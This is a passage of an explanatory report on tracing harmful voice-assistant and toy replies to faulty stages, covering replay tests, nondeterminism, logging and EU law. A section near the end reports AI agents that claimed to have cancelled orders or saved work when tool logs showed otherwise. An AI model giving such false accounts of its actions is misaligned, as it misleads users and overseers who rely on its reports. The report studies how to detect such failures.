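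These figures are from early 2025 models and should not be taken as a limit on current ones. Finding one step in a long log is also harder than choosing among the seven stages of a simple toy. The difficulty remains, though. In October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still started from the poor results that models give when simply asked for the faulty step. The paper investigates whether models lack the ability or hold relevant information that does not reach their answers.

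A different explanation is that the tests are too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure can have several valid attributions. If an agent writes code to answer a question and gets it wrong, one analyst may blame the code, while another may say the agent should have searched the web instead. Three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

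In and colleagues therefore asked each model for its opinion three times, ranked the steps by number of votes, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on simpler, automatically generated ones. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Combining models from different companies worked even better.

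The argument is convincing for shared failures, such as a misheard word that a careful model would have questioned, because a forced choice between the two stages discards information. But some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which let the experts mark any number of steps, so a strict annotator would mark minor mistakes that a lenient one ignored. A high score shows only that the models agree with the experts' opinions. Neither group corrected the suspected step to see whether the outcome changed.

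Automatic judges can also be unreliable on voice conversations. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges of 242 customer-service conversations. The judges rated the quality of each conversation and did not have to find the cause of errors, but their weaknesses matter for attribution. They differed most from people on safety. In conversations about telephone service, human safety scores were three to six times as high as the judges'. Singh and colleagues think one reason was that the judges treated transfers to a human agent inconsistently, sometimes as the safe choice and sometimes as a failure. A judge with this weakness might also misread a toy's advice to find an adult.

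The judges also scored agents much higher than people did on whether they had achieved the user's goal after a recognition error. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human reviewers disagreed more on this measure than on any other. Both judge models are now well behind the best available, but a stronger judge given only the transcript would still have no direct evidence of what the user said. If the recogniser wrote "kill me", an attributor reading that log could reasonably conclude that the recogniser worked and the user was in distress.

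### The base-rate problem

Serious model misbehaviour is rare, which makes it hard to detect even with a good tool. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a true case. A detector catches 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of all other requests (its specificity). In a million requests, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 true cases | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 other requests | About 10,000 | About 990,000 |

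Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(true case | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009

The reviewers in Singh's study took roughly 24 to 36 minutes per conversation. At that speed, checking 10,000 false alarms would take at least 4,000 hours. Checking for only one kind of harm would be much faster, but people who find nothing in a thousand consecutive alarms may well overlook a real harm in the next.

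Higher specificity helps, but even at 99.999% there would be about 10 false alarms for the 9 true ones. To confirm that specificity, a developer would need to see no false alarms in about 300,000 harmless requests, which would give about 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was below one in 100,000.

It is usually better to look for harmful replies first and then for their causes. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 100 harmful replies in the million, including all 10 cases of model misbehaviour. On those 100, the same detector would produce 9 true alarms and about one false alarm. In practice it would probably do worse, because a harmful reply caused by a misheard word can look very much like one the model invented. Finding the harmful replies also has its own base-rate problem. Even so, MacLaughlin and colleagues had good reason to look for dissatisfied users before asking which component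 was at fault.

### Trends and single incidents

An imperfect attributor can still measure changes in how often common errors occur. Suppose it catches only a third of recognition errors and wrongly flags 1% of other requests. If recognition errors rise from 5% to 6% of requests after a software update, alarms per million requests rise from about 26,200 to 29,400. Chance would normally move the total by a few hundred at most, so the increase would be obvious even though many individual labels are wrong.

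This works only if the attributor's own error rates stay the same. An update that changes how the recogniser calculates its confidence scores could change the number of alarms without changing the number of errors. After every major update, developers therefore need to have people recheck a random sample of requests, including those that raised no alarm.

An increase in rare misbehaviour is harder to detect. In the base-rate example, a doubling of true cases from 10 to 20 per million would add 9 alarms to about 10,000, and ordinary variation of about 100 either way would hide the increase. A flat line on a company's dashboard is therefore no evidence that a model is still as safe as before.

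For a single incident, an automatic label is best treated as a suggestion about what to check first, because a precision of 0.85 describes a large group of flagged requests, and a small child's request that got a bizarre reply may not resemble them. If the company has the logs that the tool needs, an investigator can usually examine them directly, compare the recording with the transcript, and then correct the suspected stage and rerun the request to test whether that stage caused the reply.

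The attributor may be more useful once the investigator has found the cause. If a toy turned "sexual" into a phrase about killing, the manufacturer could search its traffic for similar transcripts, rank them with the attributor, and have people listen to the recordings of the most likely ones. Even if this search missed most of the other cases, it could show that the first was not unique.

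## Replaying the interaction with one stage corrected

Replay means running a recorded interaction again, either unchanged or with one stage's output corrected, to see whether the harm goes away. A full test compares four versions:

1. As logged, with nothing changed.
2. With only the transcript corrected, so that it contains the words the user really said.
3. With only the route corrected, so that the request goes to the right intent, tool or model.
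4. With only the instructions or retrieved text corrected, for example by removing a suspect passage.

The developer runs each version many times and counts how often the reply is harmful. If harmful replies are common in the first version and rare in another, the stage corrected in that other version contributed to the harm.

The replay keeps the logged output of every stage before the corrected one and reruns every stage after it. If the transcript changes, the router has to run again and any search has to use the new words. Otherwise the model might receive a question about one thing and a retrieved passage about another, which the real assistant would never have produced.

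*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for finding the faulty step in an AI agent's work, replaces one step, re-runs the later ones, and treats the step as responsible if any of several replacements turns the failure into a success. This test is weak because a model that varies from run to run may succeed once by luck, so it is safer to count harmful replies over many runs.

Replays should not repeat real actions. If the assistant can phone a doctor, 200 replays could result in 200 real calls, so the developer needs stand-in tools that return the recorded results.

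### A swallowed battery

In an invented case, a parent tells a smart speaker, "My son swallowed a battery." The recogniser transcribes this as "My son swallowed a berry", and the assistant tells the parent not to worry and to wait. This advice is dangerous because a button battery stuck in a child's throat can cause severe burns within two hours.

Investigators replay the request 200 times as logged, and the assistant reassures the parent 180 times. They correct only the transcript and replay the request another 200 times. The assistant recommends emergency help every time, without reassuring the parent. A fall from 90% to zero is far too large to be chance, so the transcription error caused the reassurance.

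The result does not show that the model always handles swallowed batteries well. If it gave the bad advice with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent replays would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of 200 replays produces a harmful reply, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 1.5%. At that rate, if 10,000 parents a year asked about a swallowed battery, as many as 150 could get a harmful reply. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 replays without a failure.

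In a second version of the case, the assistant still reassures the parent in 6 of the 200 replays with the correct transcript, or 3% (95% interval about 1.1% to 6.4%). The mishearing is still the main cause of the original reply, but the model also has a fault that a better recogniser would not remove. A developer who ran only ten replays would have had a 74% chance of missing this fault.

### Was the reply acceptable for a berry?

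Even if the child had swallowed a berry, telling the parent to wait may have been wrong, because the parent had not said what kind it was. A blueberry is harmless, but a few deadly nightshade berries can kill a child. A careful assistant would have asked which berry it was and explained how to reach a poison helpline.

Investigators therefore need to establish whether the input was right and whether the reply was acceptable for the input the model received. The input includes the transcript, the route, the instructions and any retrieved text.

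| | Reply acceptable for the input received | Reply not acceptable for the input received |
|---|---|---|
| Input right | No fault | Model misbehaviour |
| Input wrong | The fault lies before the model | Shared failure |

The original reply belongs in the bottom right, at least if we accept that the assistant should ask about an unnamed berry. If the recogniser had written "blueberry", the same reply would belong in the bottom left. The six bad replies in the second version belong in the top right.

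Replaying the corrected transcript cannot show whether the advice about the berry was acceptable, because the assistant is then answering a different question. Someone has to judge the replies to the request as it was misheard. That person should know some first aid, write down what counts as an acceptable reply before reading any, and not know which version produced each one.

Such judgements are less certain than the counts make them look. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two language models labelled replies to harmful requests as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and agreed on 89.1% of them. That much disagreement would hardly affect a comparison between rates of 90% and zero, but it could easily create or hide a difference between 3% and zero.

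### Why one replay proves little

A language model normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four small models, at four temperatures and with five random starting points for each. Depending on the model, its decision changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests.

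For one model, a single reply matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends up to ten samples when combining temperatures. That may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but it is far too few to rule out a rare harm. Requests about self-harm were the most stable, though there were only 15 of them.

Temperature zero does not remove the variation. Between 5% and 12% of the requests still changed category, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how the replies themselves can differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

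(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

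Thinking Machines asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in 8. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The same effect matters at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shift noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly change. A reply is therefore most sensitive to server load where the model gives more than one token a substantial probability.

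Customers of commercial models often cannot use temperature zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven models through two services each. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected temperature zero, and four accepted it but ignored it. Suzuki sent each combination 70 requests to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, repeating each request five times on each of two days. The verdict on at least one request changed in 12 of the 14 combinations.

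Five identical replies in a row rule out only a rate of change above 45%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60% because it is inaccurate for so few runs.) The results from Gemini 3.8 Flash were especially misleading because it gave the same verdict in all five runs of each day, yet one or two of its verdicts, depending on the service, differed between the days. Replays made within a few minutes may all share the same conditions, so the 200 replays of the battery question should be spread over several days and times of day.

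The service and the hardware can also affect the output. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its full output on 31 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's. When Suzuki moved a different model to another type of chip, 30 of 650 verdicts changed despite identical prompts.

Exact replay is getting faster for companies that run their own models. In Suzuki's test, the software that removes the effect of batch size added 18% to the running time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server. However, some existing tools are not fully exact. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that the special modes of two popular server programs still produced different scores for one model, depending on how the server divided up the work. The program introduced in *Vosti* matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

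An exact replay can show that a particular prompt produced a particular reply, but not how likely that reply was, because 200 identical replays provide no more information than one. To estimate that likelihood, the developer still has to vary the random starting point.

### When the harm does not come back

If the investigators replay the battery request as logged and the assistant never tells the parent to wait, the company might announce that it cannot reproduce the problem. The original reply may have been rare, or the replay may differ from the original interaction in some important way.

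The model may have changed. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and they retire old versions with a few months' notice. A request can also reach a different model from the one requested. In an audit described in *Forty Questions* (2026), four of ten calls to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had bills that matched a service running Google's Gemma 4.

The replayed conversation may be incomplete. If the parent had said a minute earlier that the boy was eating blueberries in the garden, the original reply would be much easier to understand, and a replay without that remark might go quite differently. If the assistant relied on a machine-written summary of earlier messages and nobody saved it, a new summary may leave out the blueberries.

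Web pages change too, so the replay should use the saved passages instead of searching again. Anyone who asked Alexa about the cardiac cycle after it stopped using the vandalised Wikipedia text would have heard an ordinary answer. Search results can also vary when the documents haven't changed. When Suzuki rebuilt a common type of search index from identical data, 3 of 33 searches gave different results.

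Replays can also agree with one another but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

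Liu and Lu (2026) had a similar problem in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* when they replayed 71 real failures of an AI agent. Only 42 replayed correctly under the recorded settings, but 68 did when they reset the random number generator before each step. Most of the difference was in harmless details of the printed text, such as when a login expired. When they compared only the database and the final verdict, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 cases to 4.

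A company therefore has to define "reproduced". For a harmful reply, a sensible minimum is that the model receives exactly the same prompt as before and gives the harmful advice at a measurable rate. If the as-logged version fails this test, an absence of harm in the corrected versions doesn't show that the corrections prevented it.

### Does a successful correction identify the cause?

A correction might appear to work only because the assistant got a second chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, allow for this with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and then continues as usual. The score for a proposed correction is

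success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

They applied this to 62 failures by AI agents doing office work for an imaginary online shop, running each side of the comparison five times. Thirteen AI models tried to find the mistake in each failure and correct it with a single action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and 5 of the failures were not repaired by any model. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

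In the battery case, the replays of the unchanged log are the first control. A second control is to make an unrelated edit, such as adding "please" to the misheard request. If that also cuts the harmful replies from 90% to 20%, the reply depends heavily on exact wording, and the improvement after correcting "berry" is weaker evidence that the mishearing caused the harmful replies.

Changing a stage's output can also prevent the harm when that stage made no error. Suppose the assistant has a fixed script that sends parents to a doctor whenever a child swallows a dangerous object. Sending the "berry" request to that script would prevent the harm, but nothing in the request the router received called for it. Canale and Soulis make the same point about their score, which rewards an effective intervention whether or not it addresses the earliest cause.

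*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that tries to locate the cause more precisely. It returns to one step of an agent's work, runs the model again from there, and measures how often the run then ends badly. It can also force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

Rerunning an agent from an early step also gives it another chance at every later step, so a harmless early step can look important. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference. For example, a support agent might decide to grant an improper refund and then issue it. Rerunning the decision can prevent the refund, but once the agent has committed to it, rerunning the later steps changes nothing. The method found the right step in a simple simulation with a known cause, but Shah reports no accuracy figures for real failures.

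### When two stages are at fault

The usual rule is to blame the first stage that failed. This works well when there is only one fault. When there are two faults, correcting one stage at a time can be misleading, as two more invented versions of the battery case show. In both, the recogniser writes "berry" and the toymaker or speaker company has also given the model a bad instruction.

In one version, the assistant is instructed not to alarm parents about minor incidents. If "battery" is transcribed correctly, the assistant recognises an emergency despite the instruction. If "battery" is still mistranscribed as "berry" but the instruction is removed, the assistant would ask which berry the boy had eaten. The harm therefore requires both the transcription error and the instruction.

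In the other case, the model is instructed to say that swallowed objects usually pass by themselves. With this instruction, it gives the harmful reply even when the transcript is corrected from "berry" to "battery". If the instruction is removed but the transcript is left as "berry", the model still reassures the parent, so either fault alone is enough to cause the harmful reply.

The investigators replay each combination 200 times and count the replies that tell the parent to wait:

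| Transcript | Instructions | Both faults needed | Either fault enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | As logged | 180 | 180 |
| Corrected | As logged | 0 | 180 |
| As logged | Corrected | 0 | 180 |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0 | 0 |

When the harm requires both faults, correcting either one removes all of it, so each stage looks fully responsible. Someone who follows the usual rule would blame the recogniser and never examine the instruction. Correcting only the transcript would also lead them to blame the recogniser, because the result looks exactly like the original battery case.

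When either fault alone is enough to cause the harm, correcting only one does not prevent it, so neither stage appears to be at fault. The usual rule still attributes the harm to the recogniser, but repairing that stage alone would not have protected the child. Under Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition, neither mistake is decisive, because correcting just one would not prevent the harm. Only the last row shows that the two faults together explain the harm.

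Something similar happens in real software. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied the programs that pass an AI agent's commands to a computer and sometimes garble them. Two faulty links on one route had caused 69 failures. A replay that bypassed only the first link identified 31 of them. The other 38 appeared only after the researchers repaired that link, because its errors had been hiding those of the second.

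The study also shows that a plausible reading of a log can be far from the truth. Yang and colleagues had people label 102 failed commands and check them against other evidence. Faulty links had caused 56 of the failures. A language model that read the logs attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's own model, because the logs contained the command and the error message but not the garbled version of the command in between.

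Shah's program uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility among interacting faults. It introduces the faults in every possible order and averages how much each one adds to the rate of harm. In a simulated failure that required two bad steps, it assigned those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step a value of about zero.

That division is fair, but it doesn't show whether the harm requires both faults or either one alone is enough, which matters for the repair. If both are necessary in the battery case, the first fault introduced adds nothing and the second adds 90 percentage points, so each fault averages 45 across the two orders. If either is enough, the first adds 90 and the second adds nothing, and each again averages 45. The investigators should therefore publish the four counts as well as the scores.

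With seven stages, testing every combination of corrected and uncorrected stages would take 128 versions, or 25,600 replays at 200 per version. The log usually narrows the possible causes to two or three stages. The disagreements between experts that In and colleagues recorded would be a good place to try this, because the experts wrote down what the agent should have done at each step they blamed. Someone could replay the interactions with those corrections applied, first separately and then together.

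The company can also use the counts to work out what it must repair. If the harmful reply occurs only when both faults are present, removing the instruction would prevent this reply immediately, even if building a better recogniser takes months. If either fault alone is enough to cause it, the company has to fix both before a parent who reports a swallowed battery can rely on the answer.

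## What has to be recorded for the question to be answerable

Investigators can replay a request only if the company saved what they need before anyone knew there was a problem. In the battery case, they needed the parent's recording to learn that the recogniser had written the wrong word, and the full prompt to run the model again. The linked record of what every stage received and produced for one request is a trace. For a cascade, a reasonable minimum would be:

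| What to record | What investigators may confuse without it |
|---|---|
| The audio the recogniser received, and the wake score | Misheard words with words the user really said; a false wake with a genuine request |
| Transcript, runner-up list and confidence score | A recognition error with a model that misread the right words |
| Chosen and rejected routes, with their scores | A routing error with a bad answer from the right model |
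| The exact text sent to the model, including instructions, earlier messages and retrieved passages | Model misbehaviour with obedience to a bad instruction or repetition of a bad source |
| The model that answered, its version and its settings | A fault in the model with a switch to a different one |
| The model's reply before any filtering | Words the model composed with words from a filter or script |
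| Each filter's decision and the rule behind it | A filter that missed a harmful reply with a filter that never ran |
| The text sent to the speech engine and the sound played | A harmful reply with a speech fault |

The wake score is useful only if it is recorded with the threshold that applied at the time. On the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues studied, a score of 0.5 would fall just short of activating the device in a quiet room but would activate it during a song.

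Recognisers and routers usually discard the alternatives as soon as they select a result. Running the same input again later may produce different alternatives, especially after an update, so the system has to save the original ones when it makes the selection.

The recorded prompt should be the final text, after the software has joined the instructions, the summary of the conversation and the latest request. If a toymaker saves only the parts, nobody can be sure how the software combined them or whether it cut something to save space. The toymaker can store each version of its fixed instructions once and refer to it by number, as long as it never deletes old versions.

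For My Baby Bunny, a saved draft would show whether the model wrote "I can't help with killing you" or a filter or script supplied it.

With a direct-audio model, recordings of the input audio and the audio played to the user matter even more, because there is no internal transcript to save. If the product also displays a transcript, the log should record which recogniser produced it, so that nobody mistakes it for the model's own interpretation of the audio.

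### Identifiers and clocks

The stages of an assistant often run on different machines, each with its own log. To connect the entries, the device can create an identifier when it wakes and pass it to every later stage, including those run by other companies. A second identifier can link all the requests in one conversation. If a stage runs twice, for example because the first attempt timed out, the log also has to record which result the assistant used.

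Matching entries by time alone is risky. Suppose a child asks a toy "Can I touch the oven?" and, four seconds later, "Can I stroke the cat?" The toy answers both questions sensibly, but its clock is three seconds behind the server's:

| Event | Real time | Time in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Server receives the oven question | 10:00:01 | 10:00:01 |
| Toy says "No, it's hot" | 10:00:02 | 09:59:59 |
| Server receives the cat question | 10:00:05 | 10:00:05 |
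| Toy says "Yes, gently" | 10:00:06 | 10:00:03 |

In the log, the first reply after the oven question is "Yes, gently". An investigator could wrongly conclude that the toy had told a child to touch a hot oven, even though every stage had worked. A shared identifier would prevent this mistake. Devices should also check their clocks against the server regularly and record the difference, because the order of events can matter when two people are talking or someone interrupts.

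### Recording what each stage received

Even a log of everything each stage sent can miss a fault if the content changes before it arrives. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens to commands that AI agents send to a computer. Their main collection contained 47,828 commands from the everyday work of six developers at one company. They examined 11,982 that contained text most likely to get garbled, such as quotation marks, backslashes or very long passages, and found that 10.0% of these had changed before reaching their destination.

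Many of these changes caused no visible error. When the software between the agent and the computer merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error 80.7% of the time. When an error message did appear, it could wrongly imply that the agent had written the command badly. Of 426 commands that failed with such a message, 306 had been valid when the agent sent them.

Running an old command again could delete files or send messages, so to see what had arrived, Yang and colleagues replaced the receiving program with a harmless one that only reports the text it gets. They then used the original program's rules to compare the meaning of the two versions of the command, since two commands can look different and do the same thing.

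Yang and colleagues tested this method on the 102 failed commands mentioned earlier. Its agreement with the checked labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77. On the same commands, the three log-reading methods that Zhang and colleagues had tested on *Who&When* scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.04. The best of them attributed the failure to the connection in 29 of the 56 cases where it was at fault and in 20 of the 46 where it was not, which is little better than guessing.

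Those three methods used Qwen2.5-72B, which is far weaker than today's best language models. A stronger model might recognise the typical signs of a lost quotation mark. But missing information seems to be a large part of the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave another language model both the sent and the received text and asked whether the effect had changed, its kappa was 0.65. That question was easier and covered a different set of commands, so the scores are not directly comparable.

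The same thing could happen in a toy. Suppose its instructions end with "never discuss weapons", and a length limit cuts off the last line before the prompt reaches the model. A log of the prompt as sent would make it look as if the model had ignored the instruction. Checking for this is easier with prompts than with commands, because a prompt should arrive exactly as sent, so any difference is a fault. The company that runs the model has to record the prompt it received, or at least return a short code calculated from that text so the toymaker can check that it matches the prompt sent.

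### When an assistant announces something it has not done

Comparing speech with tool records can also expose cases where an agent claims to have done something it didn't do. *VAmoS Bench*, the July 2026 test of voice agents mentioned earlier, put 11 agents through 3,300 simulated calls to the card department of an imaginary bank. A language model judged each call using both the conversation and the tool log. In one call, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the log contained one order and no cancellation.

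Mismatches of this kind appeared in 10 of the 11 agents. The 27 cases were found by reading the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed criteria. Only seven came from criteria that directly required a truthful account. The other 20 came up while the judge was checking something else, so the true number is probably higher. The judge's error rate is unknown because nobody compared its verdicts with human ones.

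A tool log can also make a false report of success look true. Yang and colleagues asked 13 language models to save some work with a short description that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote the command correctly, but the description arrived intact in only 1 of 39 runs, and the agent reported success in 19 of the other 38. Comparing those reports with the commands the agents sent would not have revealed the error.

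If an assistant says "I've locked the front door", the trace should contain the command, the lock's response and a separate reading of whether the door is locked. If the command is missing, the model made up the action. If the lock reported success but the door stayed unlocked, the model's statement was reasonable given that report.

### Existing designs for logs

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source project for recording what software does. It represents each step as a "span", and linked spans form a trace. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies what a log of a call to a language model should contain, so that tools from different companies can read it. In April 2026, these conventions and a companion document for agents, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still had the status "Development".

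The conventions cover the middle of the chain fairly well. They have separate fields for the model a developer requested and the model that answered, which would expose a silent switch if the provider reports the name honestly. They also have fields for the conversation's identifier, the temperature and the random seed. The standard fields for a model call do not include a wake score or a list of runner-up transcripts, so a toymaker would have to add those itself.

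The most important fields for attribution are optional. A developer has to choose to record the messages sent to the model, its replies and its instructions, all of which may contain sensitive information, according to the conventions. A toymaker could follow the conventions and still have a log that includes the model's randomness setting and the length of its reply, but not the reply itself.

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, published by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka in 2017, made a more ambitious proposal. It argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing what its sensors detected and the state of its control system, so that investigators could work out why a robot had caused an accident. A follow-up in 2022 turned the idea into a draft open standard for social robots, a category close to talking toys. Flight recorders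 are useful partly because independent investigators examine them. If only the toymaker could open a toy's black box, parents would have to rely on the toymaker's account.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also been working on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was a formal draft in 2025. It covers AI systems in general, so even a finished version would probably leave toymakers to decide details such as how many runner-up transcripts to keep.

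### The conflict with privacy

The audio is the best evidence of a mishearing and also the most intrusive record an assistant can keep. It captures the user's voice, which can identify them, and any other sound in the room. A false wake makes this worse, because the people recorded don't know the device is listening. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's rules, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, requires that developers be able to switch off the recording of prompts and replies, which are only text, and lists privacy as the first reason.

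Companies have faced legal action for keeping too much. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking children's privacy law by keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. They also said Amazon had sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents asked for deletion. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and change its practices. The FTC rejected the idea that a company may keep children's recordings forever to improve its speech recognition.

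Keeping the transcript but deleting the audio is particularly bad for attribution. If a recogniser mistranscribes a harmless question as a threat, the transcript will show a threat and there will be no audio to disprove it.

Deleting audio quickly has become more common. Apple stopped keeping Siri recordings by default in 2019, and Google made saving audio from its assistant opt-in. Since March 2025, Amazon has sent all Echo requests to its servers, but users can choose to have the recordings deleted after processing. In 2025, however, OpenAI kept audio from ChatGPT's voice mode with the conversation until the user deleted it. These settings change often, so an investigator should check which ones applied on the day of the incident.

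US rules even encourage immediate deletion of children's recordings. A company can use a child's recording to answer a request without first getting a parent's consent, as long as it uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it straight afterwards. This is a sensible privacy rule, but a toymaker can comply fully and leave no way to establish what the child said.

One compromise is a short buffer. The toy keeps the last ten minutes of audio in its own memory, constantly recording over the oldest part, and saves it only when someone flags an incident. The recorder that Porcheron and colleagues used in family homes worked in a similar way, with one minute of sound. Storage is not an obstacle. Uncompressed speech with 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample needs

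16,000 × 2 × 600 = 19.2 million bytes

for ten minutes, about as much as a few photographs.

Deciding what triggers a save is harder. A parent could press a button, but might hear about a frightening reply only at bedtime, hours after the toy had recorded over it. The toy could save automatically when it detected dangerous words in the reply or signs of a dispute, such as "I didn't say that", but it would miss exchanges where the child accepted a strange answer and carried on playing. A longer buffer would help with both problems but would also store more recordings of the family's private life.

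Toymakers could reduce the intrusion by encrypting the buffer and giving only the parents the key, or by keeping audio for a day and text for longer. They could also run a second, independent recogniser on each request, save both transcripts and delete the audio. If the transcripts disagreed, an investigator would at least know not to trust the text. Two transcripts are weaker evidence than a recording, but for a toy in a three-year-old's bedroom they may be a better compromise than storing the audio.

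### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets specific rules on logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Data protection law can change either period.

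These duties would help less with attribution than they might seem to. Article 12 specifies log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, so it is unclear whether a voice assistant would have to save audio, runner-up lists or unfiltered drafts. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy the article when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording repair episodes and who had authority over each decision. This would preserve the "No, I meant..." after a bad reply, but the paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and one court case. It does not test whether the extra records make attribution more accurate.

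Providers and deployers also only have to keep logs that they control. A toymaker that rents its recogniser from one company and its model from another may control very few of the logs. However, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. This agreement could cover shared identifiers and a record of what each supplier received.

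None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to two later dates:

- 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
- 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* names toys among them.

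An ordinary assistant that plays music and answers questions is probably not high-risk, because it does not fall under either heading. The same technology could become high-risk if, for example, a school used it to grade pupils. Annex III also covers emotion recognition, so a toy that claims to detect a child's mood from their voice might have to comply from December 2027.

Other talking toys are a harder case. According to draft guidelines from the European Commission, a product's AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component or a product in its own right, and the product must require a safety assessment by an outside body. Toymakers can often assess their own toys if they follow recognised standards, so many toys may not meet the second condition.

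The first condition is also open to argument. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used only for things like convenience or user assistance, as long as safety is not involved, and a toymaker could argue that conversation is entertainment. But the amendments count any component whose failure would endanger health and safety. A toy that gives a child advice about self-harm seems to fit that description, although nobody yet knows whether regulators will agree.

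The EU's new toy law does not settle the matter. Bertuzzi reported in *Manufacturers of toys using AI set to face strict AI Act regime* (2025) that the Commission had added a paragraph to the draft under which toys containing AI would count as high-risk, and that the industry objected. The EU adopted the law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), in November 2025, but later amendments to the AI Act changed the definition of a safety component. The toy law will not apply until 1 August 2030, according to Bureau Veritas' *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025).

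Even if a toy is high-risk, parents have no duty to keep its logs, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in their private lives. A nursery that bought the same toy might have to keep them. The toymaker would have its own duty to keep them in both cases.

The amendments exempt a high-risk system from the rules if at least one unit of the same model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date and the design has not changed significantly since. A toymaker could therefore go on selling an older model for years after August 2028 without keeping any logs, though replacing the toy's language model might count as a significant change.

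## Preserving evidence after an incident, and investigating without the company's logs

A company can keep excellent logs and still lose them in the days after an incident, because automatic deletion continues, suppliers update their models, and engineers want to repair the fault at once. Digital forensics, the practice of collecting evidence from computers in a way that other people can check, offers remedies for most of these problems. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012) covers identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for NIST, the US standards institute, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Vectra AI's *Digital forensics, from evidence handling to admissibility* notes that NIST warns against using the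 guide as a manual for running an investigation, so a company that expects a lawsuit also needs a lawyer and a specialist.

### The developer's first steps

Neither document was written with talking toys in mind, but the general principles suggest this order:

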